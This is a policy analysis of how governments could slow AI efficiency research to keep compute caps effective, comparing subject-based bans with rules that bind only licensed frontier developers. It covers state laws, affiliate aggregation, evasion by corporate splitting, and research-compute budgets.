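# Restricting AI Efficiency Research by Who Does It: Rules That Bind Only Licensed Frontier Developers

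## Efficiency research, compute limits and the two ways to define a restriction

Efficiency research in artificial intelligence (AI) lets developers reach a given level of capability with less computation, or a higher level with the same computation. AI companies do it routinely, and universities and start-ups do it too. Several proposals for slowing AI would limit the computation that anyone may spend on training a model, but efficiency gains let developers do more within such a limit. Some proposals would therefore restrict the research too. Lawmakers could restrict it by subject, forbidding everyone to work on certain methods, or by organisation, requiring only the companies licensed to build the most capable models to stop. A rule about organisations is simpler to write, but research that stops at one company can continue at a university or in another country, and the company may still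 get the results.

### Training compute and effective compute

A language model learns from examples by adjusting billions of internal numbers, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the compute used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year.

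Cleaning up training text is a simple example of an efficiency gain. Text from the web is full of repeats, and the same licence notice or news agency story can turn up thousands of times. A developer who trains on all of it spends compute on passages the model has already learned. Removing the duplicates first produces an equally good model with fewer operations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts this among the easy gains that AI researchers have already used up. Many such gains together make a large difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better on a standard exam-style test than the company's GPT-3, from 2020, although both took the same amount of training compute. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) puts this gain at two- to fivefold a year.

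Effective compute is a run's training compute multiplied by the factor by which training methods have become more efficient since a reference date. If methods are three times as efficient as they were then, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is what the developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods.

### How fast a cap erodes

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose forbidding training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. If the limit never changes and methods improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at the limit has the effective compute of a run gᵗ times as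 large with the original methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues take g to be 3, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. At that rate, the multiple is 9 after two years and 243 after five. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years and fall below the limit early in the fifth year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accordingly assumes that a ceiling on training compute will not pause AI development, even if governments set it below what companies commonly use.

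As efficiency improves, inspectors also have to find smaller clusters. The MIRI draft allows clusters of up to sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, the exemption has to shrink at the same rate to give the same assurance. It would drop to about five chips after one year and to less than one before the end of the third. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them. Progress is also uneven. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold by itself, nearly two years of average progress in one step.

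The threefold figure is one of many estimates. At the low end, Gundlach finds about 1.6-fold a year in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, with data and model size held fixed. Tadepalli (October 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. That number is based mainly on the falling cost of running models, which is not quite what a training cap restricts. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses a similar method and gets around threefold from the prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

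*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year. It combines 38 tests into a single capability scale and measures how capability rises with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with one recipe. It then attributes to better methods any improvement in newer models that extra compute can't explain. The estimate depends heavily on which family is used to convert capability into compute. It is fourfold a year with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and it tries to allow for post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main run. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figure, based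 on the model that reached each capability level with the least compute to date, though its author's overall guess is closer to twentyfold.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Worth of a fixed cap after two years | Years until a 10²⁶ capability fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 2.6× | 9.8 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 6.3× | 5.0 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 9× | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 36× | 2.6 |
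| Epoch AI | 10× | 100× | 2.0 |
| MIRI, catch-up rate | 60× | 3,600× | 1.1 |

So a cap of this size might hold back today's leading capabilities for a year or a decade. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, but mostly because data is scarce. Companies often keep their training compute secret, models max out most tests within a year or two, and almost nothing is public about post-training compute.

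Extrapolating a single yearly rate may also be wrong once a cap is in force, because some methods are scale-dependent improvements, meaning that their benefit grows with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that two such changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a later correction to the ratio of training data to model size. Compute budgets grew about fourfold a year, so developers gained more from the same two changes each year. A cap would stop that part of the gain, so erosion may be slower than the table suggests. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the estimate extends to 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI also points out that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute,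 and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the compute. Distillation can quickly reproduce the abilities of existing large models within a compute cap, but it does not by itself produce abilities that no model yet has. A cap that governments imposed now would therefore probably stop limiting existing capabilities sooner than new ones.

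### Restricting research by subject

A content-based rule restricts research because of its subject or expected result, regardless of who does it. The MIRI draft is a detailed example. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone could train below 10²² FLOP without approval. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in roughly two years. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, because developers have already released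 the weights of many of these models and nobody can recall them.

Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so developers could not legally use a new efficiency method in runs of that size until officials added it to the list. Article VIII also restricts research directly. It covers training methods that would significantly raise general capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems", decentralised training that would let developers avoid monitored facilities, and work on making or designing better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains unrestricted.

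A Research Controls division inside the treaty's technical agency would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review. Nobody could do banned research, and governments could not support it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The division could redraw the categories as the field changes. In urgent cases the agency's Director-General could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, approved it. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is unavoidable here because better methods, as well as more compute, can increase AI capability.

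Subject definitions of this sort are hard to write and harder to apply. If a rule uses words like "significantly" or "dramatically", an official has to judge a result before anyone has done the work. Without such words, the rule becomes very broad. A parallel text of Article VIII, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers any change to frontier methods that would improve "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", which on its face includes an engineer's redesign of a model to make a chatbot cost less to run. A ban on new algorithms would also miss improvements in training data, which Epoch AI believes account for much of the efficiency gain, but a ban on improving datasets would apply to a hospital building a diagnostic tool. Inspectors also can't tell much from a small experiment, which could lead nowhere or produce the next transformer. Scher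 (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers worked out around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide, but adds that practitioners report many ideas that do well at small scale fail at large scale. The paper examines how governments could verify a research ban and leaves open which research they should ban.

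### Restricting research by who does it

An actor-based rule avoids that question by restricting research according to which organisations are involved. It presupposes a licensing system. A licensed developer is a company that needs, and holds, official permission to train or run the most capable models. A covered developer is a licensed developer together with the affiliates that the rule counts as part of it. The rule applies to three kinds of research. The first is research done at a covered developer by its own staff. The second is research funded by a covered developer, whether with money, chips, access to models or other support. The third is research transferred to a covered developer, which happens when it takes in outside results, code, know-how or people.

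Suppose that OpenAI holds a licence. A doctoral student who writes a better filter for duplicate text on a public grant breaks no rule and may publish it. If OpenAI pays for the student's computing time, the rule covers the filter because of that funding. If OpenAI's engineers read the published paper and build the filter into their next training run, that is a transfer. Under the MIRI draft, neither the student nor the engineers could work on the filter once officials had classed it as banned research.

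Restricting research by who does it is attractive mostly because it is easier to administer. Officials can learn from payrolls and contracts who employs a researcher and who paid for a project, and they need not predict what the project will yield. The drawback is leakage, meaning efficiency progress that continues outside the rule's reach. Even a leaky rule could keep a compute cap effective for longer, since yearly gains compound. If the rule cut the efficiency gain from threefold to twofold a year, a fixed cap would allow 32 times as much effective compute after five years, instead of 243 times. A capability that initially required 10²⁶ operations would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ after 6.6 years instead of 4.2. Whether a rule for a handful of companies could achieve a cut of that size depends on how much of the progress those companies produce and how much they can adopt from everyone else.

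Nobody appears to have proposed a restriction on efficiency research with all three hooks. The closest published proposal is from Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), who argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Stopping efficiency work would go well beyond that. Scher names OpenAI and Anthropic as high-risk organisations that would have to stop frontier capabilities research but could keep serving existing models. However, inspectors would use that list only to decide where to look first, and the underlying ban applies to everyone. A government could also slow efficiency work without mentioning it, by capping the total computation a company uses for research and development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the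 capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to a 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP). They asked for the option to slow research but did not propose a rule about whose research to slow.

No enacted law appears to restrict efficiency research by who does it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, finds that no law or current proposal even requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Recent federal measures in the United States deal with finished models. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a briefing by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a 2026 executive order under which companies may submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. It also describes a pending Senate bill, S.5061, that would require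 companies to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release.

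## Which developers the rule covers

An actor-based rule needs a test that each company can use to determine whether the rule binds it. The nearest examples are the tests California, New York and Illinois use to decide which AI developers must follow their safety laws, and a sample definition by Ball and Ramakrishnan.

### Why regulate companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their argument for company-based rules with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which owes much of its ability to the computation it does while working through a problem at length before answering, rather than to training. A small version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's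 threshold. Training compute is also hard to count. Officials would have to decide whether to include computation used to generate artificial training data, or used in a run that failed and had to restart, and two states might decide differently. A test based on a model's dangerous abilities would avoid the counting, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

Companies change more slowly than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and they think legislators without technical training can understand what those firms spend more easily than how their models work. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers largely as companies, because financial products change quickly. Some risks also have little to do with any particular model, such as a developer losing a powerful but poorly guarded algorithmic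 secret to a foreign government. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider regulating such secrets directly, but they doubt that anyone could describe the dangerous ones in advance, and the description itself might reveal something. Anyone drafting a ban on efficiency research by subject would also have to describe the dangerous research in advance without revealing it.

The sample statute defines a "covered frontier developer" as an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research and development is any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on extensive, diverse data, with the express or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above a typical human level. The wording and the $1 billion figure are illustrative.

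Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose restricting research. They leave open what covered companies should have to do, from publishing information to accepting constant inspection like that at nuclear power plants. They also raise the serious objection that their own approach covers too few developers. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for the largest firms will not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest. They reply that the largest firms will still pose distinctive risks that governments need to understand. This is a good reply for disclosure rules, since information about the largest developers is useful whatever the others do. It is much weaker for a limit on efficiency research, because a better training method undermines a compute cap no matter who finds it.

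### What could trigger coverage

Research spending is only one possible trigger. Each alternative relies on different records and misses different firms.

| Trigger | What officials measure | Who reports it | Which developers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | Yearly spending on general-purpose AI research | The company, from its own accounts | Low-cost developers; firms that book AI work under other headings |
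| Compute spending | Yearly cost of the chips and cloud services used for AI | The company; cloud providers can confirm what it rented | Developers with efficient methods or donated computing time |
| Revenue | Sales in the previous year | The company; auditors and tax authorities can check | Laboratories that live on investment; newcomers in their first year of large sales |
| One large model | Operations used to train a single model | The developer | Anyone who gets the same capability from less compute |
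| Licence | Whether the company holds a permit | The licensing agency | Firms too small to need a permit, and firms that evade the requirement |
| Named list | Whether officials have named the company | The listing agency | Newcomers that officials have not yet noticed |

R&D spending is the closest measure of the activity the rule is meant to restrict, but each company decides what to count as R&D. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition, that depends on the purpose of the work, so a firm with a large cloud business could book a new training tool as ordinary software engineering. Compute spending is harder to dispute, because a cloud provider's invoices show what each customer rented. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on defining frontier AI, suggest that providers of very large amounts of compute could be required to identify their customers. Revenue is the easiest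 to verify but has the least to do with research, because a laboratory can train a leading model on investors' money before it sells anything.

A trigger based on one large model loses coverage over time, just as a compute cap does. If methods improve threefold a year, officials would have to cut the threshold to a tenth of its previous level roughly every two years to keep covering the same capability.

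Licensing makes companies come forward if they want to train large models, so officials don't have to find them. But someone still has to decide who needs a licence, which requires one of the other tests. Naming companies on a list requires no arithmetic and takes effect immediately. But the agency then has to defend choosing one company over a rival, and keep watching for new companies.

Lawmakers can also combine triggers. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation, would cover a developer only if it has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Requiring both spares small companies, but it also exempts any developer that falls short on either. Covering firms that meet either test would close more gaps but bring more firms under the rule.

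### The tests in California, New York and Illinois

The state laws also combine a compute test with a revenue test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "frontier developer" as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Most of the law's duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses the same two tests, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins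 Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the definitions materially identical.

Lawmakers reached these tests by narrowing earlier ones. In California, they added a revenue test, then set at $100 million, to the compute test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. New York's original act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, according to an article on JD Supra. It exempted accredited universities doing academic research, and it counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. The act could therefore cover inexpensive models, but only those of developers that had also spent heavily. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* records the switch to California's revenue test.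 The new definitions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, omit the distillation clause, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

California's legislators expect their definitions to become outdated. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The department can only recommend changes, so changing a threshold takes a new statute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised the state to provide for replacing the metric a threshold uses, as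 well as its value.

These laws count an affiliate's revenue towards the $500 million threshold, but the duties fall only on the developer that trained the model. An affiliate that has trained nothing above 10²⁶ operations has no duties. This hardly matters when the duty is to publish a safety framework. But if a research restriction copied the wording, a developer could move its efficiency team to a sister company that trains only small models, and the team could continue its work there. To prevent this, the restriction would have to apply to affiliates as well as count their revenue.

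### How close the United States comes to licensing

Illinois has gone furthest towards a formal requirement. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a share of the administrative costs. The statement identifies the company, its offices and its contacts. A private company must also list every owner of 5% or more, and a public company every owner of at least 50%. The state will publish the names of the developers that file. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the same ownership lists.

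The Illinois act requires registration rather than a licence, since officials can refuse a licence but the act gives them no grounds for refusing a complete statement. The companies it covers have revenues of more than half a billion dollars, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year.

Federal officials do refuse permission to release models, although no statute requires developers to ask for it. According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria. An October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, gives two examples. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial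 release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's description of the result as licensing in practice seems fair for releases.

Officials decide on one finished model at a time. Their decisions do not cover companies or their research, so a company they turn down can continue to train and experiment. The federal government has no register of permitted developers that a research restriction could refer to. Congress would have to create a developer licence first or borrow another list, and the best candidate would be Illinois's.

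### Counting related companies together

Any threshold gives a company a reason to split into parts that each fall below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition has no clause on affiliates. They rely instead on techniques that courts and regulators have developed in other fields.

Under the best-known doctrine, veil piercing, a court disregards a company's separate legal existence and holds its owners responsible for its debts. Courts do this reluctantly. One of the cases that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, concerned a man who had split a New York taxi fleet among ten corporations with two cabs each. In 1966 the state's highest court declined to hold him personally liable on the facts alleged, because splitting a business into small corporations was not enough by itself.

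American labour law uses an integrated enterprise test to judge how closely companies work together in practice. Officials and courts consider whether the companies have interrelated operations, common management, a single office controlling labour relations, and common ownership or financial control. No single factor is decisive. Banking law relies more on numbers. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it holds 25% or more of any class of voting shares or controls the election of most directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that a smaller shareholder has a controlling influence.

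The state AI laws define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. That includes parent companies, sister companies and subsidiaries. SB 53 does not define control, so companies have to guess what counts. California's *Financial Code section 1470* uses the same wording for banks but refers to a separate definition of control. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes SB 53's affiliates as "potentially including major investors". If so, a laboratory with few sales could meet the revenue test through a wealthy shareholder. Small minority stakes are better treated as a funding link than as common control.

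Export controls offer a plainer test, based on ownership rather than control. The US government keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive controlled goods. Under the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, the restrictions also apply to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed entities, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate" (Lowenstein Sandler, *One Year Suspension of End User Controls for Affiliates of Listed*). In an example from Kharon, a firm that sells compliance data, one listed company owns 35% of a third company and another listed company owns 15%, so the third company is restricted. If the third company owns half of a fourth, the fourth is restricted too, even though the listed companies' combined economic stake in it is only 25%, because the calculation starts afresh at each level. Exporters who know that a customer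 has listed owners but cannot establish the percentage must obtain a licence, so companies cannot benefit from hiding their ownership.

The government suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 as a result of trade talks with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. During the suspension, an older standard applies. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), it covers listed entities and any parts that are not legally distinct from them, such as branches, but not separately incorporated subsidiaries unless they act as fronts. By contrast, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new export controls, in effect since November 19, 2026,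 that depend partly on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered.

### Splitting a $1.2 billion developer

Suppose a developer spends $1.2 billion a year on covered research, and the rule applies above $1 billion. The developer then splits into three companies that spend $400 million each, under a parent that spends nothing. Read literally, Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition no longer covers any of them. Adding the state laws' phrase "together with its affiliates" brings the total back to $1.2 billion, if the three still count as affiliates. The table shows the largest sum that each test would attribute to a single developer.

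| Relation between the three companies | 50% ownership | Banking control test | Integrated enterprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent owns all of each | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion if they operate as one business |
| Parent owns 49% of each | $400 million | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion if they operate as one business |
| Parent owns 20% of each; same managers and engineers | $400 million | Depends on a finding of controlling influence | Probably $1.2 billion |
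| No common owner; same managers and engineers | $400 million | Probably $400 million | Uncertain |
| No common owner or staff; the companies exchange code | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |

A fixed ownership percentage is simple to apply but easy to get around. A parent with 49% may still choose every director if the other shares are widely scattered. Under the banking test, a stake of 25% or more counts as control, and smaller stakes are left to officials' judgement. When the parent owns little or nothing, only tests that look at people and operations can treat the companies as one. A campaign-finance provision in the California Legislature's *2019 California Code* (2019) is a useful model. It adds together the political contributions of separate entities if a majority of the same persons direct those contributions. A research rule could add together the spending of companies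 if most of the same people direct their research. It would cover companies that share managers but miss those that share only engineers.

Unlike SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". This could matter for compute as well as money. If one affiliate trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds the same amount, the finished model exceeds the threshold. California's definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used", so each affiliate could argue that it used too little. In New York and Illinois, officials could treat the affiliates as one person that used 1.2 × 10²⁶. But they would have to prove coordination, and companies that only read each other's published work are not acting in concert. Aggregation does not reach much further than this. Companies with separate owners and managers are outsiders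 to one another, even if former colleagues founded them, and a rule can cover what passes between them only through its provisions on funding and transfer.

The developer can avoid the rule by selling a majority stake in just one of the three companies. If the parent keeps two and sells 51% of the third, a 50% ownership rule counts the two together as $800 million and the third separately as $400 million. Both figures are below $1 billion, so all three companies can continue their efficiency research, including the two the parent still owns outright. A licence trigger would be harder to avoid, because selling the third company would free only that company. The rest of the group would stay covered for as long as it wanted to train models that need a licence.

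Even then, the direction of the ownership test matters. Suppose one of the three companies holds the licence and the parent does not. The export rule extends only from a listed company to the companies it owns. Applied to the licence holder, it would miss the parent and both sister companies, so the efficiency team could move to one of them. The state laws avoid this by referring to common control.

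### Companies below the threshold

Some developers would stay outside the rule without splitting. Toner and Fist compare compute thresholds with the American requirement to report financial transactions above $10,000, which has led many people and businesses to break large payments into smaller ones. A developer with a $1.9 billion project could similarly spend half of it before the new year and half after, staying under $1 billion in each year. A test based on the previous year's revenue also covers fast-growing companies late. If a company's sales rise from $400 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027, it does not become a large frontier developer under the state laws until January 2028.

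Ball and Ramakrishnan expect bad-faith evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. That is plausible for an established developer that suddenly splits into three companies, but less so for a newcomer that grows to $990 million a year and stops there, since staying small is not evasion. Developers would also have a much stronger incentive to avoid this rule than they have to avoid existing laws. Few companies would reorganise to avoid publishing a safety framework, but a ban on efficiency research would threaten their ability to compete.

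A company that kept its spending below $1 billion probably couldn't carry out the largest training runs, but it could still do a lot of efficiency research. Many useful experiments need only a handful of chips, so it could run thousands of such experiments and stay well below the threshold.

The rule also misses developers that train good models cheaply. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3% of the operations in the state laws' test, so it would not have made any company a frontier developer. DeepSeek is Chinese, which raises separate problems of jurisdiction, but an American company using the same methods would fall outside the tests too. Thresholds in dollars also become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the compute for a capability that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $110 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

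Toner and Fist say "frontier AI" can mean either the most advanced AI at a given time or any model above a fixed level of risk. They think the first definition is more practical for regulation, and company-based triggers suit it well because the biggest spenders are usually near the front. A compute cap, however, is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, and each year more companies can reach that level, including less wealthy ones. Officials could lower the triggers to follow them. But to cover every group capable of useful efficiency experiments, they would have to go down to the budgets of start-ups and university laboratories, and they could no longer enforce the rule by watching a handful of companies.

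## What a covered developer is forbidden to do

Besides doing research, a covered developer answers customers' questions, watches for misuse, repairs its software and tests its models for dangers. An order to stop research doesn't settle which of these activities may continue. Lawmakers could forbid all research on models, forbid research only on certain subjects, or let the developer study any subject with a limited amount of compute.

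To compare these designs, suppose a developer controls chips equivalent to two million H100s. This size is realistic, since Epoch AI puts the world's total at around 20 million and estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The developer uses 1.3 million chips for research that makes models more capable or cheaper to train, 100,000 for other research (mostly on safety), 400,000 to serve customers and 100,000 to monitor misuse. The remaining 100,000 are idle. These proportions roughly follow an illustrative example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, which is known for its scenarios of AI development.

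### A ban on all model research

Under the broadest rule, the developer may run the models it already has, but it may not change them, train new ones or experiment with training methods. It could no longer use its 1.4 million research chips for this work, but it could use them to serve customers or switch them off.

Such a rule is easy to apply, because any training run breaks it. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for defining the work that a slowdown should restrict. Restricting that work should slow AI progress substantially, companies should not be able to escape the restriction by relabelling their projects, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on what the definition covers. A definition that covered everything an AI company does would pass all three. Westover and Sheffield still look for a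 narrower one, because they want companies to be able to spend compute on safety and to give outsiders access to models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

A total ban also makes little sense as a condition of a licence to train capable models, since the company could then sell only its old ones. Lawmakers could instead allow new models only if they follow a fixed training recipe. But engineers have to change the recipe when a run fails or new chips arrive, so officials would have to decide which changes count as research.

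### A subject test inside the company

A narrower rule could apply the definitions from a content-based ban only to covered developers, forbidding them, for example, to research methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Under a definition as broad as Dean and Larsen's, which covers anything that improves capabilities, the example developer would have to stop the work on its 1.3 million chips but could continue the other research on its 100,000.

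Broad wording does less damage in a rule that binds only licensed frontier developers than in one that binds everyone. A hospital that cleans its own data would be free to continue, and the few companies under the rule have lawyers who can ask officials for a ruling. Westover and Sheffield think it is much better to restrict some harmless work than to let through work that speeds up AI.

However, a company now gains a great deal by calling a project something else. If managers labelled a tenth of the forbidden work as safety research, that work would use 130,000 chips, more than the developer's entire safety programme. For efficiency research, small projects are a bigger problem. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little computation as negligible, which is reasonable if the aim is to control how companies use most of their chips. But Scher cites a finding that around half of the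 innovations in two leading models took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s are 0.0004% of this developer's chips. Officials would therefore have to read research plans as well as compute records.

### A budget for research compute

Under a budget, the government limits a company's research resources, and the company chooses what to research. Felipe Calero (2026) sets out the fullest version in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, though without being sure that a slowdown will ever be desirable. The proposal restricts R&D compute, which is all the computation a company uses for experiments, data generation and training rather than for serving customers.

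Each company would have a yearly cap on research compute, counted in operations and including failed runs. Below the cap, a progressive tax would make each additional unit of compute more expensive, starting at a level of use high enough to spare small firms. A separate cap on single training runs would serve as a backstop. A company could get a higher yearly cap if officials approved its safety case, a documented argument that it can manage faster progress.

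Calero targets R&D compute because most progress in methods comes from it. A model's final training run uses only about a tenth of that compute, so a limit on training runs alone would leave most experiments untouched. The one-tenth estimate comes from one laboratory in one year, with some support from the accounts of smaller Chinese companies, and Calero warns that the ratio could change.

The backstop, a limit on single runs, prevents a developer from putting its whole research allowance into one model. If a final run takes a tenth of R&D compute, the example developer would use the equivalent of 140,000 chips working for a year on its next model. If the yearly cap allowed 400,000 chips for research, then without the backstop the developer could give up its experiments and do a single run almost three times as large as planned. The backstop would also slow some efficiency research, because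 certain methods show their value only in large models. Calero gives the example of reasoning, which would not have worked meaningfully in a model the size of GPT-2, even with plenty of compute for research.

The tax is for harms that grow gradually with the pace of progress, and the caps are for harms that could arrive suddenly. In a simple version, the tax on each additional chip might start from zero at 200,000 chips and rise steadily until it equals the price of the chip at the cap. If a chip costs $2 an hour, a developer that used its full allowance would pay about $7 billion a year for the chips and $1.75 billion in tax. A developer cutting back to save on tax would drop its least valuable experiments first. But companies will be willing to pay more as research becomes more profitable, so the tax will slow them less and less unless the government keeps raising it.

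A government could also limit research to a share of each company's compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has discussed this on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing the interview, give the example of requiring 80% of compute for serving customers and 20% for research and development. For the example developer, 20% is 400,000 chips, the same as the fixed cap above. If the developer then doubled its chips, the split would allow 800,000 for research, while the fixed cap would still allow 400,000. To get back to 1.4 million research chips under the split, it would need seven million in total, more than a third of the world's supply, with 5.6 million of them serving customers. It might also inflate its customer use by giving away usage that few people want.

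Nobody knows how much a budget would slow efficiency research. In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on research that improves capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI research speeds itself up) by a year. The cap would barely affect small experiments. With 400,000 chips, the developer could run 50,000 eight-chip experiments at once, so the cap would mostly force it to choose between large experiments.

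Calero acknowledges that companies might split up to multiply their caps, and that company caps would bind only the leaders while others caught up. Research also spreads between companies through publication and other routes, so governments might have to cap the whole field. Any limit would still weaken as methods and chips improved. Restricting the research itself would address this, but Calero expects very large downsides and points to the political difficulty of telling companies, start-ups and academics what they may study. A rule that bound only licensed developers would avoid much of that difficulty.

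### Hard cases

The designs differ most on work that has more than one purpose.

| Work at the covered developer | Ban on all model research | Subject test | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an existing model cheaper to serve | Forbidden if it changes the model | Forbidden if the method also makes training cheaper | Allowed; experiments count towards the cap |
| Fixing a bug in training code | Irrelevant, since training has stopped | Unclear | Allowed; uses almost no compute |
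| Generating synthetic training data | Forbidden | Forbidden if it improves capabilities | Allowed; counts towards the cap |
| Safety research | Forbidden without an exemption | Allowed unless it also improves capabilities | Allowed; counts unless exempt |
| Research by the company's own AI agents | Forbidden | Treated like research by staff | Allowed; the agents' compute counts |

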